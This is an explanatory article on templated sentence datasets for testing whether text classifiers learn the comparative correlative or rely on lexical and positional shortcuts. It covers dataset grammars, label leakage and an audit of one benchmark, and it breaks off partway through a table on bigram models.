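# Templated sentence datasets for testing whether text classifiers learn a grammatical construction or a lexical shortcut

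## Constructions, classifiers and lexical shortcuts

A templated sentence dataset is a collection of sentences that a program produces by filling the gaps in a fixed pattern with words from lists. Researchers in computational linguistics build these datasets to test why a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to pieces of text, gets its labels right. The classifier may have learned the grammatical construction that the labels record, or it may depend on a few words that happen to appear with the right label. Both can produce the same score on ordinary test data. Because researchers control every word of a templated sentence, they can write test sentences for which the two explanations predict different labels.

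### A form paired with a meaning

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, define a construction as a learned association between a formal pattern and a range of related functions, which includes single words. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) gives examples that differ in how much of the wording is fixed. All of it is fixed in "Give the devil his due", part of it in "She jogged his memory", and none of it in "He baked her a muffin", where only the order of subject, verb and two objects is fixed. Tests of classifiers mostly concern units larger than a word, so "construction" here means a conventional pairing of a sentence form with a meaning.

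A much-studied English case is the comparative correlative, as in "The longer the bake, the browner the colour." It has two parts, each opening with "the" and a comparative adjective or adverb. It means that two quantities vary together, the second depending on the first. No word in the sentence means "if" or "depends on", so a reader gets the dependence from the arrangement. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* that even "the" is unusual here, since it does not act as the article of a noun.

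A program can't reliably identify comparative correlatives just by checking which words a sentence contains. If it looks for "the" plus a comparative, twice in one sentence, it will find "The more she practiced, the better she became", but also "Subtract the smaller from the larger" and "The way the older guys help out the younger guys is fantastic". Weissweiler and colleagues found the last two when they searched web text for roughly this pattern. A longer word list would not help, because the same words can also form a different construction. "The harder the two cats fight" is half of a comparative correlative, but "The harder two fight the cats" has the same six words and is about two tough individuals attacking some cats. Any rule that considers only which words occur must give both strings the same label.

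Other constructions share even their word order. In "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness caused the crying. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* that in "I was so happy that I saw you", the seeing caused the happiness. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) includes a third case, "I was so certain that I saw you", which has no causal link between the certainty and the seeing.

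### Getting a label out of a language model

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "comparative correlative" or "not". Most current classifiers start from a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The network turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation.

In fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small output layer to the language model and continues training the whole network on labelled sentences. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are still common starting points.

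A probe leaves the language model as it is. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The classifier is often a logistic regression: if *h* is the list of numbers for a sentence, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and answers "yes" when *p* exceeds one half. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The purpose differs from that of an ordinary classifier too. People want an ordinary classifier to do well on real text, whereas a probe measures how easily a property can be decoded from the representations, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022). A large probe might learn the task by itself, and its high score would then be poor evidence about the language model underneath.

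Prompting needs no training. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and takes the model's reply as the label. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) notes that it is still debated whether prompting can replace fine-tuning. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted large models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but fine-tuned models outperformed most of them on genre and topic. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned models of the BERT family competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. So people still train classifiers on labelled sentences, and it still matters what the classifiers learn from them. Rozner and colleagues also warn that when prompting is used to test grammar, a correct reply usually takes some skill at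 following instructions or reasoning about language, so a model can represent the construction and still fail the prompt.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions. A lexical shortcut predicts the label from which words occur, or from which words two sentences share, without using their grammatical arrangement. If a shop trains a classifier to detect complaints using letters from a month when every complaint was about a kettle, a classifier that flags the word "kettle" will do very well on those letters but mislabel a later one praising a kettle. A surface shortcut uses some other simple property of the string, such as its length, the position of a word or which words are adjacent. If all of that month's complaints, and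 no other letters, were over a hundred words long, a classifier could do just as well by counting words, but it would mislabel the first long letter of praise.

MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs with labels for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" goes with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. They selected ten patterns that correlate with a label, among them shared words, negation and the length of the second sentence. Then they had a language model edit each pattern out of real examples while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measured whether a classifier's prediction shifted. Predictions shifted for nine of the ten patterns with a fine-tuned BERT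 and for six with RoBERTa. A classifier may not rely on a pattern even when it correlates strongly with a label, so reliance has to be tested separately. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was about 10.

Not every word rule is a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on film reviews, with a single BERT model, and none of the thirteen word patterns they could test counted as exploited. They had expected this because reviewers express their opinions through sentiment words, so "dreadful" is decent evidence of a bad review. Word rules are suspect for constructions because there the label depends on how the words are arranged.

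One might hope that a good language model makes the problem go away. There is ample evidence, according to *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), that even relatively small models learn the formal properties of rare constructions. But a classifier on top of such a model need not use what the model has learned. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, froze a language model, trained one linear layer on its representations and planted shortcuts in the training texts. In one set-up a planted token agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training texts, in 90% of the other half and in none of the test texts. They compared standard training with a method that penalises cues whose link to the label differs between the two halves. The second method scored between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points higher on the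 reversed test in all nine settings they tried. Both methods adjusted the same weights over the same representations, so the better information was available all along, and standard training had put too much weight on the planted cue. (These were tasks like sorting news by topic, so the result carries over to grammar only by analogy.)

### Ten sentences and three rules

The problem fits into a dataset of ten sentences.

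| Comparative correlative | Not a comparative correlative |
| --- | --- |
| The more she rests, the calmer she feels. | The taller boy sat behind the shorter girl. |
| The more it rains, the deeper the river gets. | The older house stands near the newer church. |
| The more you stir, the thicker the sauce becomes. | The colder room is above the warmer kitchen. |
| The more they argue, the later we leave. | The faster train left before the slower bus. |
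| The more he reads, the slower he talks. | The younger nurse thanked the older doctor. |

A grammatical rule that answers "yes" when two parts of the sentence have the form and meaning described earlier gets all ten sentences right. So do a rule that answers "yes" whenever "more" occurs and a rule that looks for a comma. All three would also score 100% on another hundred sentences built the same way, so accuracy on such data cannot show which rule a classifier has learned. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with pictures. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network could have solved the task using shape or the number of white pixels, but it learned location, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the objects.

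Moving the objects, for sentences, means writing cases like these:

| Test sentence | Correct label | "More" rule | Comma rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The longer the bake, the browner the colour. | yes | no | yes |
| The more expensive ticket includes the better seat. | no | yes | no |
| The sooner we start the sooner we finish. | yes | no | no |
| In the end, the more careful driver took the longer road. | no | yes | yes |

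The grammatical rule still classifies all four sentences correctly, the "more" rule classifies none correctly, and the comma rule classifies two correctly. Two out of four is chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the sentence when two labels are equally common. If nine in ten sentences are positive, a program that labels every sentence positive scores 90%, so researchers usually balance the labels. A score far below chance is also informative, because a classifier can only be wrong that consistently if it is responding to some feature of the sentences.

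Four sentences are too few to support these conclusions, because a classifier that guesses at random gets all four right one time in sixteen. Over 1,000 independent sentences, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% is very unlikely to be luck.

### Templates and minimal pairs

Templates are an easy way to get the thousand sentences. A template is a fixed sequence of function words and empty slots. The program fills each slot with a word, called a filler, drawn at random from that slot's list. The number of possible sentences is the product of the list lengths, so three slots with ten fillers each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Each sentence takes its template's label, so nobody has to annotate it.

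Marvin and Linzen (2018) made an early and influential case for templated datasets in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. Earlier studies had taken difficult sentences from corpora of existing text. Marvin and Linzen objected that such sentences are rare, that automatic parsers make more mistakes on them, and that natural sentences introduce confounds. They instead wrote templates as small grammars. The simplest consists of "the", a subject from one list (author, pilot and so on) and a verb from another (laughs, smiles), and a program generates every combination. They produced about 350,000 pairs of sentences.

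Each of Marvin and Linzen's test items was a minimal pair: two sentences that differ only in the feature that decides the label. "The author laughs" is grammatical and "The author laugh" is not. A language model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. To check for shortcuts, Marvin and Linzen also tested a model that only counts sequences of up to five words. It scored about 50% where other words separated subject and verb, which suggests that familiar word sequences were not enough to identify the grammatical sentence in those pairs. It scored 6% on pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here", presumably because "most students" is the more common phrase. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that these pairs differed in word frequency as well as in grammar.

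The comparative correlative has no single word to switch, so Weissweiler and colleagues used matched pairs, each with a positive and a negative sentence made from the same words in a different order, like the two sentences about the cats.

Templates limit variety and naturalness. Weissweiler and colleagues acknowledge that their template covers only one type of comparative correlative and could never produce "The more, the merrier". Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg raise a deeper objection, that slots in real constructions restrict their fillers in ways that word classes do not capture. For example, "Orange is the new black" works but "Orange is the new oil" does not. They would rather adapt sentences from corpora and have people rate them for naturalness. Marvin and Linzen had already restricted fillers slightly, using separate lists of animate and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences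 in which an apple laughs, but they considered some artificiality useful because it removes semantic cues.

A newer compromise is to let a large language model choose the fillers. Oba and Sugawara (2026) made 43,000 pairs this way for *CxMP*. Native speakers checked 896 items, and the majority chose the intended answer for 96.65% of them. This agreement is high, but the design no longer guarantees that the labels are correct.

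The number of sentences is also a little misleading, since a thousand sentences built from ten verbs still test only ten verbs. In Marvin and Linzen's simplest template, a 2018 neural model scored 100% with "is" and "are" but 60% with "swims". Marvin and Linzen criticized natural sentences for containing confounds, while *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* describes natural sentences as less prone to accidental correlations than templated ones. Both can be right, because a template removes the correlations its designer thought of but repeats any the designer missed in every sentence it generates, like the comma in the left-hand column of the ten-sentence dataset.

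## Building matched sentences from a template

Weissweiler and colleagues used the same words in their positive and negative sentences so that a classifier could not tell them apart by word choice. The appendix to their 2022 paper includes the two grammars that generate the sentences, one for training and one for testing, so readers can check what the classifier could have seen.

### Six words in two orders

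The grammars are context-free grammars, which are lists of rules that each replace a symbol with words or further symbols, whatever stands around it. The rules that matter most build half a sentence:

- positive half: "the" + comparative + "the" + numeral + noun + verb
- negative half: "the" + comparative + numeral + verb + "the" + noun

"The harder the two cats fight" follows the positive pattern. "The harder two fight the cats" follows the negative one, which reorders the same words and so changes their grammatical roles.

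| Word | "The harder the two cats fight" | "The harder two fight the cats" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first "the" | part of the construction | article of "the harder two" |
| harder | adverb: how they fight | adjective: which two |
| second "the" | article of "the two cats" | article of "the cats" |
| two | modifies "cats" | stands in for a noun |
| cats | subject | object |
| fight | has no object | has an object |

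A numeral is one of the few English words that can switch roles like this without changing form, because it can stand without its noun. Elazar and Goldberg (2019), in *Where's My Head?*, call this a numeric fused head, where the main noun of the phrase is missing and readers supply it from context. An ordinary adjective would not work in this slot. "The harder the hungry cats fight" is grammatical, but "The harder hungry fight the cats" is not.

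The verb has to make sense both with and without an object. This excludes "sleep", which doesn't work in the negative ("two sleep the cats"), and "devour", which doesn't work in the positive ("the two cats devour"). The comparative must serve as both adverb and adjective. "More quickly" is excluded because the intended negative, "The more quickly two fight the cats", can only be read as half of a comparative correlative. All the numerals are two or higher and all the nouns are plural, so the verb needs no "-s" in either order.

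### The slots and their fillers

Each of the four slots has ten fillers, and no filler occurs in both grammars.

| Slot | Training fillers | Test fillers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative | worse, earlier, slower, deeper, bigger, smaller, flatter, weaker, stronger, louder | faster, quicker, harder, higher, later, longer, shorter, lower, wider, better |
| Numeral | twelve to twenty-one | two to eleven |
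| Noun | lions, pandas, camels, pigs, horses, sheep, chickens, foxes, cows, deer | cats, dogs, girls, boys, men, women, people, humans, mice, alligators |
| Verb | push, attack, chase, beat, believe, boil, box, burn, call, date | slam, break, bleed, shake, smash, throw, strike, shoot, swallow, choke |

("Fight" is in neither list, so the grammars could not produce the paper's own example.)

With a single comparative, each grammar allows 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 cores in each order. Another rule allows two comparatives in the slot, as in "harder and longer", which gives 10 + 100 = 110 ways to fill it and 110,000 cores. The two halves of a full sentence are filled independently, so there are 110,000², or about 12 billion, combinations, but the verbs always come from the same set of ten.

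Separate lists give the test a held-out vocabulary: its fillers never occur in the training sentences. If a classifier learns to associate "sheep" with the positive label, that association cannot help it at test time. The template is not held out, because both grammars use the same two word orders.

### Phrases before, between and after the halves

A comma, a semicolon or nothing at all separates the two halves. A minimal sentence from the test grammar and its matched negative look like this:

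- The harder the two dogs shake, the longer the five mice strike.
- The harder two shake the dogs, the longer five strike the mice.

To find out whether extra material would confuse a language model, Weissweiler and colleagues added optional phrases in three places. An opener can precede the first half, anything from "Nowadays" to "I recently read in a really interesting book that". Either half can end with a time phrase, a place phrase or both, which allows 66 endings such as "after the night under the bridge". Between the halves the program can insert a short phrase like "without a pause", or a longer remark. With an opener, two endings and a remark, the positive sentence above might become:

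"It is clear that the harder the two dogs shake under the bridge, and by the way, I believe that this is not always true, the longer the five mice strike after the night."

The negative rules add the same phrases in the same places. The training and test grammars share more vocabulary in these phrases than in the four main slots. Every opener in the test grammar also occurs in the training grammar, the six closing comments ("this is always true" and so on) are the same, and "the night" is in both. This overlap should do little harm, since none of these phrases favours either label. The grammars also contain a leftover rule for naming cities, Munich in one and London in the other, but no other rule refers to it, so no city appears in the sentences.

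### Balancing length and position

Weissweiler and colleagues also wanted to rule out shortcuts based on four positional features: sentence length, the position where the construction starts, the position where its second half starts, and the distance between those two starts. The long example above has 34 words. The construction starts at word 5 and its second half starts at word 26, so the distance is 21.

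For each feature *f* they built a separate dataset:

D_f = ⋃ (over v in f_v) ⋃ (over l in {positive, negative}) S(D, v, l, n)

Here *D* is the full pool of sentences, f_v is the set of values the feature can take, and *S* draws *n* sentences with value *v* and label *l*. The two union signs combine the draws for every value and both labels. Each sentence length then has as many positive sentences as negative ones, so knowing the length does not help a classifier predict the label. They generated 1,000 sentences for each value of each feature for training and another 1,000 for testing.

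The training sentences come only from the bottom quarter of each range, between v_min and v_min + ¼(v_max − v_min), while the test sentences cover the whole range. The purpose was to test whether a classifier trained on short sentences with little distracting material could handle longer ones. Weissweiler and colleagues call the bottom quarter of the range the lowest quartile, but it need not contain a quarter of the sentences. The printed grammars allow sentences of 12 to 56 words, so the training sentences would have at most 23 words and the test sentences up to 56. The actual limits may have been narrower, because the researchers balanced within "a certain range of values".

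Balancing is partly a second safeguard for these sentences, because every positive rule has a negative counterpart of the same length and the labels would be roughly balanced anyway. The formula makes the balance exact and lets the researchers report a score for each value. Balancing matters more for the natural sentences they also collected, whose lengths may differ between the two classes.

### What the matching guarantees

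A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs, so it must give the two sentences about dogs and mice the same label and gets one of them right. Its accuracy on a set of complete pairs is therefore exactly 50%, however it was trained.

The printed grammars don't guarantee complete pairs, though. The program chooses a label and then fills the slots at random, and nothing requires it to write the same words in the other order as well. None of the sample sentences in the appendix appears with its partner. But the grammars do make any given collection of words equally likely under either label, so a rule based on word counts has an expected accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy on a finite test set may be somewhat higher or lower by chance.

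Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, used the same logic as a routine check. They ran a bag-of-words model on every task that should require word order, and treated any score above chance as a sign of lexical bias to fix in the dataset. Natural text easily fails this check. They cite a 2016 experiment in which averaged word vectors scored 70% at judging the order of words in a sentence, although averaging discards the order. They infer that the model was using which words generally tend to come first.

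Weissweiler and colleagues' classifier also takes an average as input. A language model produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the classifier receives the mean of those vectors. Whether that mean contains any information about word order depends on how the model represents position.

As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, BERT starts by adding three vectors for each token: one for the token itself, one for its position and one for the input sentence it belongs to. When there is only one sentence, the last of these is the same for every token and can be ignored. If *u_i* is the vector of the token in position *i* and *p_i* the vector of that position, the mean over *n* tokens is

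(1/n) Σ (u_i + p_i) = (1/n) Σ u_i + (1/n) Σ p_i

The sum of the token vectors depends only on which tokens occur, and the sum of the position vectors depends only on how many tokens there are. Matched sentences have the same tokens and the same length, so their mean vectors are identical. At this stage no classifier can tell the sentences apart from their means, even though every vector contains information about position.

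For BERT this holds only until the next step, layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each vector's numbers from that vector and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose word A has the vector (1, 0) and word B has (0, 3), and the two positions have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Order | Sums | Mean of the sums | Normalised sums | Mean after normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
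| A, B | (3, 0) and (0, 5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B, A | (2, 3) and (1, 2) | (1.5, 2.5) | (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The means agree before normalisation but differ after it, because each token's divisor depends on the combination of word and position. In the PaddleNLP library's version of BERT, the module that contains the three tables of vectors also does the normalisation. A researcher who takes that module's output as the lowest layer therefore gets means that could differ slightly between the two orders.

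The study also included DeBERTa, a 2020 model that handles position differently. According to *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021), DeBERTa uses relative positions in its attention step, where each token's vector takes in information from the others, and adds absolute position vectors only in the last layer. Its input vectors depend only on the words, so their mean is the same for both orders, with or without normalisation.

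All three models are transformers, networks built from layers of attention. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that in a transformer without any position signal, reordering the input only reorders the output vectors at every layer. Their mean therefore stays the same. So if a probe on averaged vectors separates the matched sentences, the language model must have combined words with their positions.

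A classifier may tell matched sentences apart without using much grammar, because the sentences can still differ in their pairs of neighbouring words. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) swapped two adjacent words in sentences from books and tested whether classifiers could detect the change. Averaged word vectors scored 50.8%, about chance, but a simple classifier that also counted pairs of neighbouring words scored 63.8%.

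In *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, a journal version of the study, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) add a warning that logistic-regression probes are not robust to confounding variables. They still say that a strength of the design is that no surface pattern indicates the class. This is wrong, because "the" directly follows a comparative in every positive sentence and no negative one.

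### Whether the labels are right

The matching is useful only if the negative sentences don't contain the construction. In a footnote, Weissweiler and colleagues note that "The harder two fight the cats" has another reading, which they consider very improbable. "Two" can be the whole subject, with "the harder" describing the fighting. The string then means something like "the more fiercely two of them fight the cats", which is half of a comparative correlative.

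That is plausible for the half on its own, but less so for a whole sentence. Take "The harder two shake the dogs, the longer five strike the mice." The intended reading is two separate statements, one about a harder two and one about a longer five. Statements like these normally need an "and" between them, but the generated sentences have only a comma, and some don't even have that. The comparative correlative needs no "and", and "longer" works naturally in it as an adverb. A reader might well choose this reading, which the label excludes. Weissweiler and colleagues report no judgements from readers, so the share of doubtful negatives is unknown. If it is large, a classifier that separates the two orders is partly separating one kind of comparative correlative from another.

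Conneau and colleagues also worried that their altered sentences might be acceptable by accident, so they paid people to judge 1,000 test sentences for each task that used such alterations. The majority judgement matched the label for 98% of the sentences in the task with swapped words, but for only 81.2% in a task where the researchers had replaced a noun or verb. In one of these sentences, someone pulls out a large round onion instead of a cork, which is odd but acceptable English.

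The positive sentences have problems too, mostly because the program fills the slots at random. The appendix includes "the bigger the eighteen sheep date" as half of a positive training sentence. "Bigger" doesn't work as an adverb, so it is hard to say what quantity is supposed to vary. The absurdity of sheep dating need not make the label wrong, since, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, any English speaker understands a sentence about a turquoise giraffe reciting a sonnet. Several other training comparatives, such as "smaller" and "flatter", also make poor adverbs. Most of the test comparatives ("faster", "harder", "later", "longer") are good adverbs, which helps the positive sentences but also makes the unwanted reading of the negatives easier. The labels may therefore be wrong in different ways in training and testing.

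The long remarks between the halves also cast some doubt on the labels. After "and then I said that you believe that this is always true", a reader may no longer connect the second half with the first, but the label is still positive.

Careful word choice could have prevented some of these problems. For their own generated sentences, Ettinger and colleagues used only nouns for people and verbs that could take any of those nouns as subject or object, and they inspected large samples by hand. Fourteen nouns and verbs were enough for thousands of sentences like "the student called the man". Restricting the vocabulary this way is harder for the comparative correlative, because the numeral, the verb and the comparative each have to play two roles.

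*Computational Approaches to Construction Grammar and Morphology* (Weißweiler, 2025), the doctoral thesis of the dataset's first author, is more critical of the dataset than the original paper. Weißweiler calls the way the pairs were built "not organic" and concedes that even after adjustments it was difficult to guarantee that they were minimal. Weißweiler's later work turned to sentences that form close pairs without reordering, such as "I was so happy that I cried" and "I was so certain that I saw you".

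Another option is to use no negative examples. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) takes 54 comparative correlatives from an existing dataset, hides each comparative in turn and has a language model predict the missing word. The score is the share of comparatives among the most probable words that together make up 85% of the model's probability. This method avoids the question of whether "the harder two" is a noun phrase, but it relies on a program to identify the comparatives among the predicted words. Because the program labels each word within the full sentence, it may label a word as a comparative just because the construction requires one there.

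## How the label leaks into templated data

Label leakage occurs when some property of a dataset, other than the construction, lets a classifier predict the label. A template repeats any leak across thousands of sentences, but leaks are easier to find in templated data than in natural text because the template's rules are short enough to read in full.

### Kinds of leak

Two collections of templated minimal pairs contain several kinds of leak. BLiMP (2020), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each testing one point of English grammar. Zorro (2021) has 23 similar sets with a simpler vocabulary, for models trained on speech to children. Both use Marvin and Linzen's method of scoring language models. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues wrote, for each set, a short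 rule that ignores grammatical structure. Each of the four rules below chooses the right sentence in every pair of its set.

| What leaks | Set | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word | Zorro, superlatives | Choose the sentence with "more" or "fewer". |
| Length | BLiMP, a set on reflexive pronouns | Choose the shorter sentence. |
| Position | Zorro, questions that reach into a subordinate clause | Choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the". |
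| Adjacent words | Zorro, questions about a subject | Choose the sentence where "who" does not come right before "the". |

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote these rules while looking at the pairs, so the rules show that a shortcut exists but not that any model uses it.

Optional phrases can also leak the label. Weissweiler and colleagues avoided this by giving both classes the same openers and endings. If their rules had allowed "People have told me that" only in positive sentences, a classifier could have identified many positives from that phrase alone.

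One class may also contain odder sentences than the other. BLiMP's templates produce sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", which BLiMP treats as harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that the oddness may still interact with the grammar under test. In the comparative correlative grammar, the positive sentences are odder, because training comparatives like "flatter" make poor adverbs in the positive order but ordinary adjectives in the negative one. A classifier could learn to label odd sentences positive, though the better adverbs in the test list should weaken this cue.

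Near-duplicates are a risk whenever a researcher splits templated data at random. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, collected six fillers for each gap in a template and combined them in every possible way, which produced about 91,000 examples from 28 templates in one dataset and 602,000 from 30 in another. A random split would put sentences that differ by only one phrase in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could do well by copying the label of the most similar training sentence. The separate word lists in the comparative correlative dataset prevent this. Its training data still contains duplicates, since one sentence about lions and deer appears twice among the ten printed samples, even though the grammar can generate billions of sentences.

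Finally, a classifier may recognise the template itself. Rozen and colleagues argue that a model that improves after training on templated examples may have learned the dataset instead of the phenomenon. Their 2019 BERT classifier had trouble applying what it learned from simple sentences to complex ones and failed to generalise from one range of numbers to another.

Newer and much larger models are also sensitive to templates. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on statements of fact. They reserved one sequence of parts of speech for each kind of fact, such as which country a place is in. With the familiar template, the instruction-tuned models completed 90% to 94% of the statements correctly, even when antonyms reversed the meaning. When a fact appeared in another kind's template, accuracy fell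 to between 40% and 56%. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. A dataset with one positive and one negative template is especially vulnerable, because a model can get the same answers by recognising the template as by recognising the construction.

### An audit of the comparative correlative grammar

The following audit is this report's own analysis of the printed rules, and its scores are predictions, not published results. It starts from the categories that stand next to each other in each order:

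- "The harder the two dogs shake": comparative + "the", "the" + numeral, numeral + noun, noun + verb
- "The harder two shake the dogs": comparative + numeral, numeral + verb, verb + "the", "the" + noun

The word after the comparative is "the" in every positive sentence and a numeral in every negative one, so a classifier can predict the label from that word alone. When the program joins two comparatives, as in "harder and longer", that word follows the second one. The table gives the expected accuracy of four simple classifiers, first on new sentences made from the training words and then on sentences made from the test words.

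| Classifier | Training words | Test words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of single words | 50% | 50% |
| Counts of word pairs | 100% | 50% |
| Counts of part-of-speech pairs | 100% | 100% |
| "Positive if the third word is 'the'" | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The classifier that counts single words stays at chance because the two orders use the same words. A word-pair classifier does very well as long as the vocabulary stays the same, because there are only ten training comparatives and it soon sees "louder the", "bigger the" and the other eight such pairs, always in positive sentences. It cannot tell the orders apart on the test vocabulary, because every pair that distinguishes them contains an unseen comparative, numeral, noun or verb, and familiar pairs like "under the" are equally common in both classes. Replacing each new word with a single "unknown" symbol would not help either, since the two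 orders would become "the ? the ? ? ?" and "the ? ? ? the ?", which contain the same five pairs.

A classifier that counts pairs of parts of speech doesn't have this problem, since "harder" and "louder" are both comparatives. It scores 100% if the tags are correct and somewhat less if an automatic tagger makes mistakes. Some tag sets also distinguish comparative adverbs from comparative adjectives. With those, counting individual tags may be enough, because "harder" is an adverb in the positive order and an adjective in the negative order.

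The third-word rule labels a positive sentence correctly only if the sentence has no opener and has a single comparative in its first half. If the program chooses among the alternatives in each grammar rule with equal probability, half of the sentences have no opener and half have a single comparative there, so the rule gets a quarter of the positives right. It gets every negative right, because none of the openers puts "the" in third place. Its accuracy is therefore ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 62.5%. It gets eight of the ten printed training samples right. The shortest possible sentences, at 12 words, have no room for an opener or an extra comparative, so the rule is always right on them. Its accuracy is lower on longer sentences. A classifier whose accuracy declines with length may therefore be using a position rule rather than losing track of the grammar.

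Held-out vocabulary thus keeps a classifier from relying on specific word pairs, but not from relying on pairs of word categories. The classifier in the original study may have been able to use category pairs because it worked on representations from a pretrained language model. Such a model has encountered "harder" and "louder" in similar contexts many times, so its representations of them are probably similar. A probe that learns "comparative before 'the'" from one list of words could therefore apply it to the other.

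This rule involves some grammar, since it depends on identifying comparatives, but it is not the comparative correlative. In "The more she practiced, the better she became", the word after each comparative is "she", so both this rule and the rule about the third word reject an ordinary instance of the construction. The category rule also accepts unrelated sentences, such as "The judges gave the taller the prize." Weissweiler and colleagues also collected natural sentences to cover more types, but a near-perfect score on the templated sentences alone would fit a classifier that had learned either the construction or a shortcut.

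### Repairing the template

The obvious repair is to delete the later "the" from both orders:

- positive: "The harder two cats fight"
- negative: "The harder two fight cats"

A numeral now follows the comparative in both the positive and the negative, so the rule about the third word no longer works. But the numeral comes before a noun in the positive and a verb in the negative, so a classifier that counts category pairs still scores 100%.

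Trying other orders will not solve this. The repaired half has five categories ("the", comparative, numeral, noun, verb), and each occurs once, so its neighbouring pairs fit together in only one order. Two different orders therefore always differ in at least one pair.

The repair also makes the labels less certain. "The harder two cats" can be read as a noun phrase, like "the younger two children", and the positive half then becomes a plain statement about two tough cats. The negative half still has the unwanted reading in which "the harder" describes the fighting. People would have to judge the full sentences before anyone used them.

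What does help is to use several templates and cross them, so that each cue occurs equally often with each label. Two cues, each present or absent, need four templates per label:

| "The" right after a comparative | Noun right after a numeral | Comparative correlative (first half) | Not a comparative correlative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | The harder the two cats fight | The two judges gave the taller the prize |
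| yes | no | The harder the two fight | The two gave the taller the prize |
| no | yes | The harder two cats fight | The two cats fight the harder two |
| no | no | The harder two fight | The harder two fight the cats |

With equal numbers of sentences in all eight cells, a rule that uses either cue, or both together, scores 50%.

These templates still leak the label, because a verb always comes directly before "the" in the right-hand column and never does in the left-hand column. Adding an object to some of the positives ("The harder the two cats fight the mice") would weaken that cue, and some negatives would have to lose their objects. "Gave" and "prize" also occur in only one column. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of templates, so *k* cues need 2^(*k*+1) templates, which is 16 for three cues and 64 for five. Some combinations of label and cues may have no grammatical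 sentence.

Some cues are part of the construction and can stay. Both parts of the comparative correlative open with "the" and a comparative, so a classifier that responds to those parts is using the construction's form. The cues worth crossing with the label are accidents of the template, such as the numeral.

### How far simple models get

Researchers have found the same weakness in other templated tests by running models too simple to represent sentence structure. One well-known test uses questions with a relative clause, such as "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" Linguists often use these questions to argue that children must know some grammar innately, because young children hardly ever hear one. In 2005 Reali and Christiansen trained a bigram model, which only tracks pairs of adjacent words, on speech to one-year-olds. The model scored the grammatical question higher than an ungrammatical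 one, such as "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", in 96% of templated pairs.

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87%, and worked out where the success came from. The model estimated the probability of a word *b* after a word *a* as

P(b | a) = ½ × count(a b) / count(a) + ½ × count(b) / N

where *N* is the number of words in the training text. If a pair never occurs there, the first term is zero and only the frequency of *b* matters. The two questions about the boy differ in three pairs each (probabilities multiplied by 100,000):

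| Question | Pairs and their probabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Grammatical | "who is" 134.84, "is crying" 0.04, "crying hurt" 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | "who crying" 0.04, "crying is" 7.18, "is hurt" 0.03 |

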